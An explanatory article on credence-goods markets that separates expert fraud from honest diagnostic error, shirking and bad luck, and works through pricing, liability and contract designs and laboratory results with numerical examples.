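# Honest diagnostic error and deliberate fraud in expert services that clients cannot check

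## Services the client cannot check, and four ways an expert can be wrong

A credence good is a service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was the one they needed. Car repair, medical treatment and legal advice are the usual examples, and advice from an AI system can be another. The expert who sells the service also determines what the client needs, and the client has to trust the answer because they lack the training to check it. Economists have studied such markets for half a century, focusing mostly on cheating. But an expert can also give wrong advice and believe it, for example after skipping or misreading a test. Safeguards that work against cheating often do little about sincere mistakes, and the client usually cannot tell which has happened.

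The term "credence good" comes from Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, who added it to an older classification of goods. A shopper can inspect a search good, such as clothing, before paying, and can judge an experience good, such as wine, by drinking it. Buyers learn little about the quality of a credence good even after using it. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, points out that new brake shoes work just as well whether the old ones were faulty or the mechanic replaced them too early, and that a patient gets along as well after losing a healthy appendix as after losing a diseased one. Later trouble does not prove that the service was bad either, since a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up.

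(Some economists also use the term for organic food or dolphin-friendly tuna, where buyers know what they want but cannot check that they got it. That is a different problem, since nobody has to diagnose anything.)

### The standard model in numbers

Most later work builds on a model by Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*. A client has either a minor or a major problem and does not know which. An expert diagnoses the problem, provides a treatment and charges the client. The minor treatment cures only the minor problem, while the major treatment cures either one. For example, a new engine gets the car moving even if all it needed was oil.

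Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, assigned numerical values to this situation for a laboratory experiment with 936 students, and their design became the template for the field. A solved problem is worth 10 to the client and an unsolved one nothing. The minor treatment costs the expert 2 and the major treatment 6. Half of all clients have the major problem. If the expert posts a price of 3 for the minor treatment and 7 for the major one, six outcomes are possible.

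| Client's problem | Treatment given | Price charged | Client's gain | Expert's profit | Joint gain | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Minor | 3 | 7 | 1 | 8 | Correct |
| Minor | Major | 7 | 3 | 1 | 4 | Overtreatment |
| Minor | Minor | 7 | 3 | 5 | 8 | Overcharging |
| Major | Major | 7 | 3 | 1 | 4 | Correct |
| Major | Minor | 3 | −3 | 1 | −2 | Undertreatment |
| Major | Minor | 7 | −7 | 5 | −2 | Undertreatment and overcharging |

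Undertreatment does the most damage, because it turns a joint gain of 4 into a loss of 2. Overtreatment wastes 4, the difference between the two costs. Overcharging wastes nothing at first because it only moves 4 from the client to the expert, but clients who fear it may put off repairs or stop coming. A client who pays 7 and gets back a working car gains 3, whether the repair was a necessary major one, an unnecessary major one, or a minor one billed as major. Clients can detect only undertreatment, because the problem persists.

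Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, work out what happens without any safeguard in a version of this market that they then ran with agents built on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. A selfish expert always gives the minor treatment and charges the higher price. Clients foresee this and expect an even chance of a cure, which makes the visit worth 5 to them before they pay. Staying at home is worth 1.6 and prices are whole numbers, so they will pay at most 3. At that price the client gains 2 on average and the expert 1, and no client with a major problem is cured.

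### Two remedies for cheating

One remedy starts from verifiability, meaning the client can check which treatment the expert provided, though not whether it was the right one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their article with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. Verifiability rules out overcharging, so both rows with a false bill drop out of the table. In the remaining rows the expert's profit is always 1, because 7 minus 6 and 3 minus 2 both equal 1. Economists call such prices equal markups. The expert gains nothing by lying about the diagnosis, and the model assumes that she then tells the truth.

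If the markups differ, the expert will recommend whichever treatment earns her more. If the major treatment were priced at 9, she would earn 3 on it and recommend a new engine for every car. At a price of 5, she would lose 1 on it and never recommend it. A client who knows the expert's costs (a very strong assumption, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit) can therefore predict the advice from the price list. This is why competition favours equal markups in theory. By Erlei and Meub's calculation, the best offer from an expert who always sells the major treatment leaves the client with 3, and the best offer from one who always sells the minor treatment leaves 2. Honest treatment at prices of 3 and 7 leaves 5. A seller without competitors would also choose equal markups, but would charge 6 and 10 and keep most of the gain. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest a possible real example in garages that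 set a standard time for each job and charge one hourly rate.

The other remedy is a rule that the expert must solve the problem. She can charge either price, and the client cannot see what she did, but she cannot give a minor treatment for a major problem. Since she will always charge the higher price, clients look only at that one, and competition pushes it down to 5. Her costs average 4, so she earns 3 on each minor case, loses 1 on each major case and makes an average profit of 1. Overtreatment would cost her 4 more and bring in no extra revenue. Everyone pays the same fee and gets the right repair, much as under an insurance policy, and the client again gains 5.

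The literature calls this rule "liability", but "must-solve rule" would be a better name. The model assumes that the expert cannot undertreat. Legal liability applies only after the event, and the client has to notice the failure, sue and prove the case. A court will often ask whether the expert took proper care, not whether the problem went away. Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge this gap. A badly repaired car may run for months and then stop for an unrelated reason, and an owner with a long guarantee has less reason to look after the car. In medicine, the right treatment often fails, and nobody can prove to a judge whether a pain has gone.

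Experiments with human subjects supported only half of the theory. In the markets without competition or reputation, Dulleck and colleagues found that clients traded about half the time without the must-solve rule and more than 80 percent of the time with it. Efficiency, roughly the share of the possible gains that traders achieved, rose from under 20 percent to over 80. Verifiability made no significant difference. Sellers seldom posted equal markups. Most chose prices that made the minor treatment more profitable, and with verifiability alone the undertreatment rate was 60 percent. But 27 percent of sellers with no safeguards gave every client the right treatment in all 16 rounds, which the theory of selfish experts cannot explain.

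### When the expert does not know the answer

Both remedies assume that diagnosis shows the expert the client's true problem with certainty, and in the laboratory version at no cost. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), which reports experiments with human and AI experts on the same numbers, explicitly describes diagnosis as a free signal with 100 percent accuracy. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside unseen effort and differences in ability in a footnote because they considered them less specific to credence goods, though not less important. Fourteen years later, *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reported that most of the field still assumed a perfect diagnosis, and usually a free one.

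Without that assumption, the remedies are much less effective. Equal markups remove the profit from misreporting a diagnosis, but they do not correct a mistaken diagnosis or pay the expert for the effort of making an accurate one. The must-solve rule is no more effective as a practical instruction, because an expert who mistakes a major problem for a minor one will give the minor treatment and believe she has followed the rule.

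Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment*, gave some of their experts a signal that was right only 70 percent of the time. Economists call that probability the signal's precision. If experts honestly follow such a signal in the market above, with prices of 3 and 7 and a hundred clients, fifteen clients with a major problem will get too little service and fifteen with a minor problem will get too much. These errors reduce the joint gain by a quarter, from 600 to 450.

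A wrong recommendation can have at least four causes. The expert may be lying, which is the case the standard model covers. She may be shirking, putting less effort into diagnosis than the client's interest calls for. *Experts vs. Discounters* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2007) studies this case, where effort is costly to the expert and the client cannot observe it. She may lack skill. *The Role of Diagnostic Ability in Markets for Expert Services* (Liu, Rasch and colleagues, 2020) models a market in which one kind of expert is always right, the other is right with some probability between one half and one, and the client cannot tell them apart. The weaker kind makes false positives and false negatives unintentionally. Or the expert may have done everything well but been misled by a sign that pointed to the wrong diagnosis.

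One car can illustrate all four ways an expert can be wrong. It occasionally stalls when the engine is warm, but never while a mechanic is watching. The cause is a loose plug on the engine's control unit, which a mechanic could clean and refit as a minor job for 3. Instead, the owner pays 8 for a new control unit. Fitting the new unit means pulling the plug off and pushing it firmly back on, so the stalling stops. At these prices, the garage earns 2 on the new unit and 1 on the plug.

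In the first version, the mechanic finds the loose plug in ten minutes but commits fraud for the extra profit by telling the owner that the unit has failed.

Now suppose she never finds the plug. The proper test is to drive for an hour with a recorder attached and wait for the engine to stall. Instead, she reads the stored fault code, which points to the control unit, and remembers that the unit is usually at fault on this model. She tells the owner so, believing it, and goes home on time.

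A less able mechanic does make the drive. The car stalls and the recorder shows a voltage drop at the plug, but she concludes that the control unit is failing. A better-trained colleague would have recognised a bad contact from the same trace.

Finally, a mechanic with both the skill and the patience can still be wrong. The plug happens to hold for the whole drive, and the unit, hot that afternoon, gives one reading outside its limits. Any competent mechanic would have replaced the unit on that evidence.

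In each case the owner drives off with a bill for 8, a car that no longer stalls and, if he followed the folk advice, the old control unit in the trunk. The old unit proves that the mechanic replaced something, but not that it was broken. If the mechanic had made the opposite mistake and cleaned the plug when the control unit was failing, the owner would have found out the next time the car stalled, perhaps weeks later, but he still wouldn't have known what had happened in the workshop.

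Suppose the garage cuts the price of the new unit from 8 to 7, so that markups are equal. The lying mechanic loses her reason to lie. The other three have no reason to change their advice, because they did not base it on the profit from the control unit.

Shirking does not fit neatly into either fraud or accident. The mechanic skipped the test drive on purpose, for her own benefit, knowing that the owner would have wanted it and could not find out. Yet the advice she then gave was sincere. Whether it counts as honest error or deliberate misconduct depends on whether we judge it by what she believed or by how she came to believe it. (If she also bills for the test drive, she is lying about her work, not about the car.) Distinguishing shirking from lack of skill or bad luck matters in practice because she could change her effort tomorrow if she had a reason to. The kind of skill that Liu and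 colleagues have in mind comes from talent and experience and takes far longer to acquire, and no incentive would have given the unlucky mechanic a different reading.

The literature sometimes fails to separate error from fraud. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a field experiment in Switzerland in which Gottschalk and colleagues sent one patient, who needed no treatment, to 180 dentists. Fifty recommended treatment. The review counts every such recommendation as unnecessary "and hence as fraudulent". That inference holds only if dentists never misread a healthy tooth. Dulleck and Kerschbamer make a similar inference when they cite an old US Department of Transportation estimate that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary as a sign that clients are right to fear fraud. Some of those dentists and mechanics were probably lying. Others may have looked too briefly, or looked carefully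 and got it wrong, and nobody can tell from the totals how many there were of each.

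## Why honest pricing does not pay for careful diagnosis

In the standard model, the expert already knows what is wrong, and equal markups keep her honest. Bester and Dahm (2018), in *Credence goods, costly diagnosis, and subjective evaluation*, study the case where she must first diagnose the problem at her own expense and the client cannot observe her doing it.

In their model, the expert and the client both start out knowing only how common each problem is. The expert can pay for a diagnosis, which is usually right, or choose a treatment without one. The client sees which treatment he gets but not whether she made a diagnosis first. If the minor treatment fails, he comes back for the major one, which always works, but he has lost time. Only he knows whether the minor treatment worked, so the contract can depend on what he says about the result but not on the result itself.

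| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Worth of an immediate cure to the client | 10 |
| T_L | Expert's cost of the minor treatment | 2 |
| T_H | Expert's cost of the major treatment | 6 |
| q | Probability that the problem is minor | 0.5 |
| σ | Signal precision | 0.9 |
| δ | Present value of 1 received or spent a period later | 0.5 |
| c | Expert's cost of a diagnosis | varies |
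| k | A fixed profit for the expert, set by bargaining | 1 |

The first four values match the laboratory market described earlier. With δ at 0.5, a cure on the second attempt is worth 5 to the client instead of 10, and the second treatment costs the expert the equivalent of 3 today instead of 6.

### What a diagnosis is worth

Suppose the client had the expert's skills and did everything himself. He could choose the major treatment at once and gain 10 − 6 = 4. Or he could try the minor treatment first. Half the time it works and he gains 8. The other half he wastes 2 and then gains 4 a period late, which is worth 2 today, so he ends up with nothing. Trying the minor treatment first therefore also gains him 4 on average.

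A diagnosis improves on both. Out of a hundred clients, 45 have a minor problem that the signal identifies correctly, and each gains 8. Another 45 have a major problem that it identifies correctly, and each gains 4. Five with a minor problem get the major treatment and still gain 4 each. Five with a major problem get the minor treatment first and gain nothing. The total is 560, or 5.6 per client before the cost of diagnosis. Without a diagnosis the gain is 4 per client, so diagnosis is worthwhile if it costs no more than 1.6.

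A diagnosis is worth less when the problem is easier to predict. If only a quarter of clients had the minor problem, the limit would fall from 1.6 to 0.6.

### Why equal markups fail

With equal markups, the expert in this setting earns the same k on every course of treatment, including one that begins with a failed minor treatment. If k is 1, a minor treatment is again priced at 3 and a major one at 7, but a major treatment that follows a failed minor one is priced at 6.

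At these prices, she has no reason to lie, but she also has no reason to diagnose carefully. She earns k whether she recommends the major treatment to everybody without a diagnosis or starts everybody on the minor one. If she diagnoses carefully and follows the signal, she earns k − c. A diagnosis that costs her 0.5 halves her profit. Bester and Dahm point out that this would hold with any number of problems and treatments, since an expert who recovers her treatment costs plus a constant makes the same profit whichever treatments she provides, and any spending on diagnosis reduces it.

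A separate fee for diagnosis would not help, because the mechanic could collect it and skip the diagnosis, and the client could not tell from the replaced part in the trunk that she had done so.

### What a contract can achieve

To get a diagnosis, the client has to make both shortcuts less profitable than diagnosing. Starting everybody on the minor treatment is the easier shortcut to discourage, because it leads to more failures, which the client can observe. Half of those clients come back, whereas only one in ten of a careful expert's minor treatments fail. A failure does not prove that the expert skipped the diagnosis, since even a careful diagnosis is sometimes wrong, but a contract can make failures expensive for her.

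Giving everybody the major treatment leaves no such trace, because it always works and every client goes home cured. A careful expert who correctly found a major problem would have produced the same result. Someone who saw a hundred of a lazy expert's bills might notice that she never finds a minor problem, but each client sees only his own. Penalties for failure even push her towards the major treatment, so the contract has to pay well for minor treatments that succeed.

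In Bester and Dahm's solution, the client pays a single price for the minor treatment, and the expert must provide the major one at no further charge if it turns out to be necessary.

| Course of treatment | Expert's cost | Price with equal markups | Bester and Dahm's price | Her profit at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major at once | 6 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Minor, which works | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
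| Minor, which fails, then major | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

Their price of 4.5 consists of 2 for the minor treatment, 1.5 for the even chance of a second treatment costing 3, and the fixed profit of 1. An expert who gives everybody the major treatment earns 1 per client. One who starts everybody on the minor treatment earns 2.5 half the time and loses 0.5 half the time, so she also averages 1. Out of every 100 clients, a careful expert earns 2.5 on each of the 45 whose minor problem she recognises, earns 1 on each of the 50 she gives the major treatment, and loses 0.5 on each of the five whose major problem she misses. She averages 1.6 per client before the cost of diagnosis, so she will diagnose carefully if that costs no more than 0.6 per client.

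The general condition comes from the same comparison. Take the expert who gives everybody the major treatment as the starting point. The price of the minor treatment contains (1−q)δT_H to cover a possible second treatment. With probability qσ the client has a minor problem and the signal shows it, so she keeps that amount. With probability (1−q)(1−σ) he has a major problem and the signal misses it. She then has to provide a second treatment worth δT_H, having received only (1−q)δT_H for it, and loses qδT_H. Her expected gain from looking is

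qσ(1−q)δT_H − (1−q)(1−σ)qδT_H = q(1−q)(2σ−1)δT_H.

So a contract can induce a diagnosis only if

**c ≤ q(1−q)(2σ−1)δT_H.**

In the example the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.6.

The product q(1−q) measures how uncertain the problem is before diagnosis. It is largest, at 0.25, when minor and major problems are equally common, and falls to zero when every client has the same problem. It is hard to design a payment that makes careful diagnosis worthwhile for an expert who can guess well without it, like the mechanic who relied on the usual fault for that model.

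The factor 2σ−1 is the difference between the chance that the signal is right, σ, and the chance that it is wrong, 1−σ. It is 0 when the signal is no better than a coin toss and 1 when the signal is always right. When the signal is less precise, the careful expert pays for more failures that were not her fault, and her reward for care shrinks.

Finally, δT_H is the present value of the expert's cost of treating the client a second time. This penalty makes her careful, and the client cannot abuse it. He might falsely claim that the repair failed if that got him a refund, but he has no use for a new engine when the old one is running.

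Bester and Dahm compare their solution with a proposal to pay American hospitals one price for a bypass operation and all related care over the following 90 days, including readmissions. They argue that a hospital that cannot bill again after choosing the wrong treatment has a reason to find out which treatment is right. The usual argument for such prices is that they control costs.

### The effect of delay

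In the example, any diagnosis costing between 0.6 and 1.6 is worth having, but no contract can induce it. When the minor treatment fails, the client loses 5 because the delay halves the value of a cure worth 10, but the expert bears only the cost of the second treatment. To make her bear the client's loss too, the contract would have to pay her 5 less after a failure than after a success. That would raise the limit on the cost of diagnosis from 0.6 to 1.6, but every cured client could then save 5 by claiming that the treatment had failed.

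Such a contract would work if a court could observe the result. The expert would receive the full value of the cure minus a fixed amount, bear all the costs herself, and diagnose whenever it was worthwhile. Only the client knows the result, though, so he must not pay less after reporting a failure than after reporting a success. Setting the two prices equal, as Bester and Dahm do, gives the expert the strongest reward for success that doesn't give the client a reason to lie about the result.

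Delay also weakens the penalty, because the expert discounts the second treatment just as the client discounts the cure. The table varies δ and keeps the other numbers the same as before.

| δ | Diagnosis is worth having up to a cost of | A contract can induce it up to a cost of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 1.15 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

At δ = 1 delay causes no loss that a contract would have to pass on to the expert, so a contract can induce every diagnosis worth having. This is partly because fewer diagnoses are worth having when the client can try the minor treatment first and lose nothing by waiting to see whether it works. At δ = 0 a second treatment comes too late to be of any use, as when the problem is urgent or the first treatment is irreversible. The standard model is equivalent to this case, since the client gets only one treatment. No contract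 that relies on the choice of treatment and the client's report can then induce a diagnosis that costs the expert anything, although in the example the diagnosis would be worth up to 1.5.

When a diagnosis is worth having but no contract can induce it, the best remaining contract openly skips it. If a diagnosis costs 1, the client and the expert together lose 0.6 by skipping it (4.6 with a diagnosis, 4 without). They might agree on the major treatment for every client, so half would get more than they needed. An investigator who counted unnecessary treatments would find a rate of 50 percent, although nobody had lied and both sides had chosen the best contract available.

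In the model, prices that make a diagnosis worthwhile for the expert also keep her honest, because it makes no sense to go to the trouble of getting information and then ignore it. But prices can keep her honest without making a diagnosis worthwhile. The first result holds strictly only for two treatments and two possible signals. With more of them, Bester and Dahm warn, an expert might diagnose carefully, report some findings truthfully and lie about others.

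### Delegated expertise

Employers, investors and governments also pay people to find things out for them. Economists often call this delegated expertise, after Demski and Sappington's article *Delegated Expertise* (1987). Bester and Dahm place that article among earlier work on diagnostic effort outside the credence goods setting.

Köhler (2004), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts for Experts*, finds that the obvious contract, which pays the expert when events confirm the advice, is generally not the best way to get an expert to acquire and reveal information. Köhler suggests that such contracts are still common because employers do not know how much it costs the expert to make the information more precise. For cases where nobody can verify the truth, Azrieli (2021) considers hiring several experts and paying them well when their reports match.

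Who makes the final decision also matters. In Bester and Dahm's model, the client leaves the choice of treatment to the expert, and the prices lead the expert to choose well. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an article in the *American Economic Review*, studies an expert who chooses what to learn about and whose interests only partly match those of the person consulting him. If the expert has the final say, he finds out what suits him best and does it. If he can only advise, the other person discounts advice based on such research, and anticipating this can lead the expert to gather information that is equally useful to both. A client who keeps the final decision can therefore affect what an expert looks for, as well as what he recommends.

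### Paying separate experts for diagnosis and treatment

Darby and Karni suggested separating diagnosis from treatment as a remedy for fraud, since an expert gains nothing from recommending a repair that somebody else will carry out. But separation alone does not pay the expert for diagnostic effort. *Personal research, second opinions, and the diagnostic effort of experts* reports experiments with 244 participants in markets where the two tasks are already separate, and low diagnostic effort remains a problem there.

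Bester and Dahm use the second expert for a different purpose. In their contract, the client always pays the same total, and his report determines how the two experts divide it. Here is one version for the running example.

| Course of treatment | Client pays | Diagnosing expert receives | Treating expert receives | Treating expert's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major at once | 7 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Minor, which works | 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
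| Minor, which fails, then major | 7 | −3 | 10 | 5 |

The client cannot save anything by lying about the result. The diagnosing expert earns 1 on average without a diagnosis, whether she sends every client for the major treatment or starts every client on the minor one. With a diagnosis she earns 2.6 − c, so she will diagnose whenever it costs no more than 1.6. A diagnosis is worth having up to exactly that cost, and the same construction works for any value of δ.

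This is possible because the treating expert receives the money that the diagnosing expert loses after a failure. If one expert did both jobs, she would pay the fine to herself and lose nothing. If the money were returned to the client, he would be tempted to invent failures.

But the treating expert now earns 5 whenever the minor treatment fails and nothing otherwise. The model assumes that he cannot spoil a treatment and that the client can see which one he provides, but a real mechanic in his position would have a motive to clean the plug badly. Bester and Dahm must also assume that the two experts make no secret side payments. With these numbers, two experts who shared their income would earn the most by skipping the diagnosis and starting every client on the minor treatment, for a joint profit of 3.5 per client. Careful diagnosis would earn them 2.85 before its cost.

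*Information acquisition, referral, and organization* (Grassi and Ma, 2016) shows that making referrals efficient can weaken the treating expert's incentive to keep costs down. In the model, one expert handles easy cases more cheaply and the other complicated ones, like a tax preparer and an accountant. Either can make a hidden effort to find out how complicated a case is. If they work independently, the first expert refers difficult clients for a fee but does not take full account of what they will cost the second. If both belong to one organisation that charges the referring expert for those costs, referrals become efficient, but the expert who does the work has little reason to limit costs that the other will bear. Grassi and Ma conclude that the organisation does better only where such cost-saving effort matters little.

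Separation also has practical limits. A doctor can prescribe a drug and leave a pharmacist to sell it, but a surgeon may discover the problem only while operating. Seeing two experts takes more of the client's time, and the second may have to repeat some of the first's work.

Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003) are more pessimistic in *Second Opinions and Price Competition*. Their experts also make a costly diagnosis that nobody can observe, but they compete on price and the client can consult several of them. The market falls short of even the best possible result when effort is hidden. According to Bester and Dahm, the market remains inefficient when Pesendorfer and Wolinsky separate diagnosis from treatment.

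In Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's model, all treatments cost the same, none is a larger version of another, and a careful diagnosis is always right. These assumptions should make the problem easier, since an expert who has found the answer has no reason to misreport it. The disagreement with Bester and Dahm probably comes from what the experts' pay can depend on. In Bester and Dahm's contract, the diagnosing expert loses money when the client reports a failure. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky rule out payments based on success and do not consider payments based on the client's report. Their diagnosing expert therefore earns the same from a wrong answer that the client accepts as from a right one, and separation does not change that. She has a reason to be careful only because the client might compare opinions.

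### Clients who take the diagnosis elsewhere

Bester and Dahm's client must commit before the diagnosis to the treatment the expert chooses. Most car owners, however, can hear the mechanic's diagnosis and then drive to a cheaper garage. Dulleck and Kerschbamer study this problem in *Experts vs. Discounters*. In their model, experts can diagnose without error, while discounters cannot diagnose but sell both treatments at cost. Unlike in Bester and Dahm's model, the client can prove that a treatment failed, so a warranty is enough to stop experts from recommending the minor treatment without a diagnosis.

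The harder problem is stopping the expert from recommending the major treatment without a diagnosis. She can make her advice credible only by earning more on the minor treatment than on the major one. Because sellers in this model cannot commit to prices below cost, competition leaves her with one possible price list. She diagnoses for free, sells the major treatment at cost, and recovers the full cost of diagnosing everyone from the clients who need the minor treatment. If a diagnosis costs 0.5 and half the clients need the minor treatment, she has to charge 3 for a minor treatment that costs her 2.

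A client who hears that he needs only the minor treatment can now save 1 by going to a discounter, and will do so if the extra trip costs less than that. If all such clients leave, nobody pays for the diagnoses. In general, the expert can stay in business as an honest adviser only if switching costs the client at least c/q, the cost of a diagnosis divided by the share of clients with the minor problem. Otherwise, in the simplest version of the model, experts stop giving advice. Clients in the example would then buy the major treatment from a discounter without knowing whether they needed it. Skipping diagnosis would save 0.5 per client but waste an average of 2 on unnecessary treatment.

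At some switching costs, experts may instead deliberately become a little unreliable. Suppose the extra trip costs 0.6 and the client loses 10 for every period in which the problem persists. Experts then diagnose three clients out of four and tell the rest, without looking, that their problem is minor. As a result, one in five of the clients who hear "minor" has a major problem. Clients who hear "minor" stay with the expert because her warranty pays them 2 if the treatment fails, while the discounter offers no warranty. The one-in-five chance of collecting 2 is worth 0.4, which together with the 0.6 saved on the trip just makes up for the expert's higher price. If her diagnoses were always right, the warranty would be worth nothing to these clients and they would buy from the discounter.

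Many car and computer repairers avoid the problem by charging for the diagnosis and waiving the fee if the client has the repair done there. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that this removes the client's reason to leave but gives the expert a new way to cheat. She can skip the diagnosis, claim to have found a major fault, and tell the client that the parts will take weeks to arrive and he would be better off going elsewhere. He then leaves, and she keeps the diagnosis fee.

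## What happens when the diagnosis itself is unreliable

An expert can look carefully, say what she believes and still be wrong, like the mechanic who missed a loose plug because it held for the whole test drive. If she knows how often her tests are wrong, she has to decide how far to trust them, and prices and penalties can lead her to trust them too much or too little. In the 2026 version of their paper, Balafoutas and colleagues report how 576 students at the University of Innsbruck behaved in a market designed around this problem.

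In their market, 40 percent of clients have a major problem, and a cure is worth 150 to the client. The minor treatment costs the expert 20 and sells for 60. The major treatment costs her 60 and sells for 80, 100 or 120, depending on the round. If she gives the minor treatment to a client with a major problem, she pays him 50 in compensation. This is a softer version of the must-solve rule because she may undertreat if she pays the compensation.

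### Why equal markups fail under noise

Both markups are 40 when the major treatment is priced at 100. If the diagnosis is always right, an honest expert never pays the penalty and gains nothing by lying, as in the standard model.

Suppose the signal is right only 70 percent of the time. Out of a hundred clients, 60 have a minor problem, and the signal is correct for 42 of them. It also wrongly indicates a minor problem for 12 of the 40 clients who have a major one. So 12 of the 54 "minor" signals are false, or 22 percent. After such a signal, the minor treatment earns the expert 40 − 0.22 × 50, or about 29, while the major treatment earns a certain 40. A selfish expert therefore gives everybody the major treatment.

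At a price of 80, she follows the signal whichever one she gets. The major treatment earns her only 20, so after a "minor" signal she prefers the minor treatment, which earns her 29. After a "major" signal, the chance of a major problem is 61 percent and the minor treatment would earn her about 10, so she gives the major one.

In general, let r be the chance of a major problem after a "minor" signal, R the chance after a "major" signal, and t the penalty. A selfish expert follows the signal if

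**r × t ≤ markup on the minor treatment − markup on the major treatment ≤ R × t.**

The table applies this condition to the numbers of the experiment.

| Signal precision | r | R | Major-treatment prices at which a selfish expert follows the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 50 to 100 |
| 90% | 0.07 | 0.86 | 57 to 97 |
| 80% | 0.14 | 0.73 | 64 to 93 |
| 70% | 0.22 | 0.61 | 70 to 89 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.50 | 75 to 85 |

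The equal-markup price of 100 is at the edge of the range when the diagnosis is perfect and outside it when the diagnosis is any less precise. So the pricing rule that stops an expert who is sure of the diagnosis from lying is wrong for an expert who is unsure.

This result requires both the noise and the penalty. Without a penalty, equal markups would leave her indifferent between the treatments however precise the diagnosis, but she would also lose nothing by undertreating. In *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets*, Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023) set out the theory behind the experiment and recommend combining a higher markup on the minor treatment with compensation for failure. Bester and Dahm's contract, designed to reward careful diagnosis, has the same structure.

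### Overtreatment as insurance

For the expert in this market, the major treatment is insurance against her own mistakes, and the client pays the premium. Liu and colleagues cite a European survey of health workers that suggests something similar happens with antibiotics. Among the reasons prescribers gave for writing prescriptions they would rather not have written, an uncertain diagnosis was common: 26 percent said it had happened at least once in the previous week. (When the fear is of a lawsuit, doctors call it defensive medicine.)

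Whether this is fraud depends on what she tells the client. If she says his problem is major, she is telling him something she thinks is probably false. She could instead say honestly that it is probably minor but that she would rather be safe, and he would still pay 100 instead of 60.

Such overtreatment is not always wasteful. Leaving aside the cost of the diagnosis, treating every client in this market for a major problem produces a joint gain of 90 per client. Following a signal that is right 70 percent of the time produces 93.6, and following a perfect one produces 114. Most of the shortfall from 114 therefore comes from the signal's errors, and ignoring the signal adds only 3.6. If the signal were right less than about 65 percent of the time, giving every client the major treatment would be better than following it.

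### What experts did in the laboratory

Each student kept the role of client or expert for 24 rounds and met a randomly chosen partner in each round. Some experts always received a perfect signal, others always received one that was right 70 percent of the time, and a third group chose how precise their signal would be and paid for that precision. The experts only chose a treatment and did not talk to their clients.

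Experts followed a perfect signal in 76.8 percent of cases and the weaker one in 70.4 percent. The difference is in the predicted direction but much smaller than it would be among purely selfish experts. Prices had a larger effect. *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report on the same experiment, gives combined rates for both groups of 84.1 percent when the major treatment cost 80, 72.5 percent at 100 and 64.4 percent at 120. A selfish expert with the weaker signal would have ignored every "minor" signal at the two higher prices, but many experts clearly did not. Even at 80, where following the signal was also most profitable, experts went against it about one time in six.

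Balafoutas and colleagues warn that greed may not explain all the overtreatment. Their theory assumes that experts do not mind risk, but a cautious expert might choose the major treatment to avoid the penalty and protect the client from a failed repair. A precision of 70 percent is also close to the point where choosing the major treatment would be the right policy anyway. They add that experts could use a noisy signal as an excuse to overtreat, telling themselves that it might be wrong. Because they did not ask experts how likely each problem seemed, they cannot distinguish caution from excuse.

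Experts who described themselves as more willing to take risks were no more likely to follow the signal, and if anything followed it slightly less often. This is weak evidence against caution as the reason experts didn't follow the signal. A single question about risk is a crude measure, and the comparison includes experts with perfect signals, who had no diagnostic risk to avoid.

### The effect of insurance

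In half the rounds, an insurer paid for the treatment in return for a fixed premium of 80 from the client. Insurance does not change the expert's profit, so a selfish expert should behave as before, but it changes what a kind expert should do. With the weaker signal and a price of 100, a client who pays for himself keeps about 60 on average if the expert follows the signal and 50 if she always gives the major treatment. An insured client does not pay the difference in price, so he is better off with the major treatment, which always works.

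An expert's kindness to the client can then make matters worse. At a price of 80, a selfish expert with the weaker signal still follows it, but an expert who values the client's money at more than 0.4 of her own always gives an insured client the major treatment, at the insurer's expense.

In the experiment, insurance reduced the share of signals that experts followed from 75.9 to 71.5 percent. The experts' generosity in a separate test, where they divided money with strangers, did not reliably predict who followed the signal, with or without insurance, so the data do not confirm that kindness was the reason.

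Insurance nevertheless raised the joint gains, because 98 percent of insured clients accepted treatment, compared with just under 90 percent of uninsured clients. The experiment's rules made such high acceptance almost inevitable. Insured clients paid the premium even if they refused treatment, so refusing left them with a loss of 65, while accepting left them with a loss of at most 30. The gain might be smaller where people can choose whether to buy insurance.

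### How much precision experts bought

Experts in the third group could buy a signal with a precision anywhere from 50 percent, which was free but gave no information, to 100 percent, which cost 10. Full precision was best for the expert and client together. Moving from 80 to 100 percent cost 6.4 more and, if the expert followed the signal, added 13.6 to the joint gain. Experts most often chose 80 percent precision, which cost 3.6. Only 14 percent of choices were for full precision, and 18 percent were for no information.

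A selfish expert's best choice depends on the price of the major treatment. At a price of 80, she would buy the 80 percent signal, which gives her an average profit of 23.6, compared with 22 for the perfect signal and 20 for no signal. At 100 or 120, she would buy nothing, because she would give the major treatment regardless of the signal. The actual averages hardly followed this pattern.

| Price of the major treatment | Selfish expert's spending on diagnosis | Average spending in the experiment |
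|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 120 | 0 | 4.1 |

So experts paid for information even when the prices gave them no reason to, and they spent the most where the theory of costly diagnosis predicted they would spend nothing. This is encouraging, but a perfect signal cost an expert only about 12 euro cents, and a mechanic may be less willing to spend an hour on a test drive.

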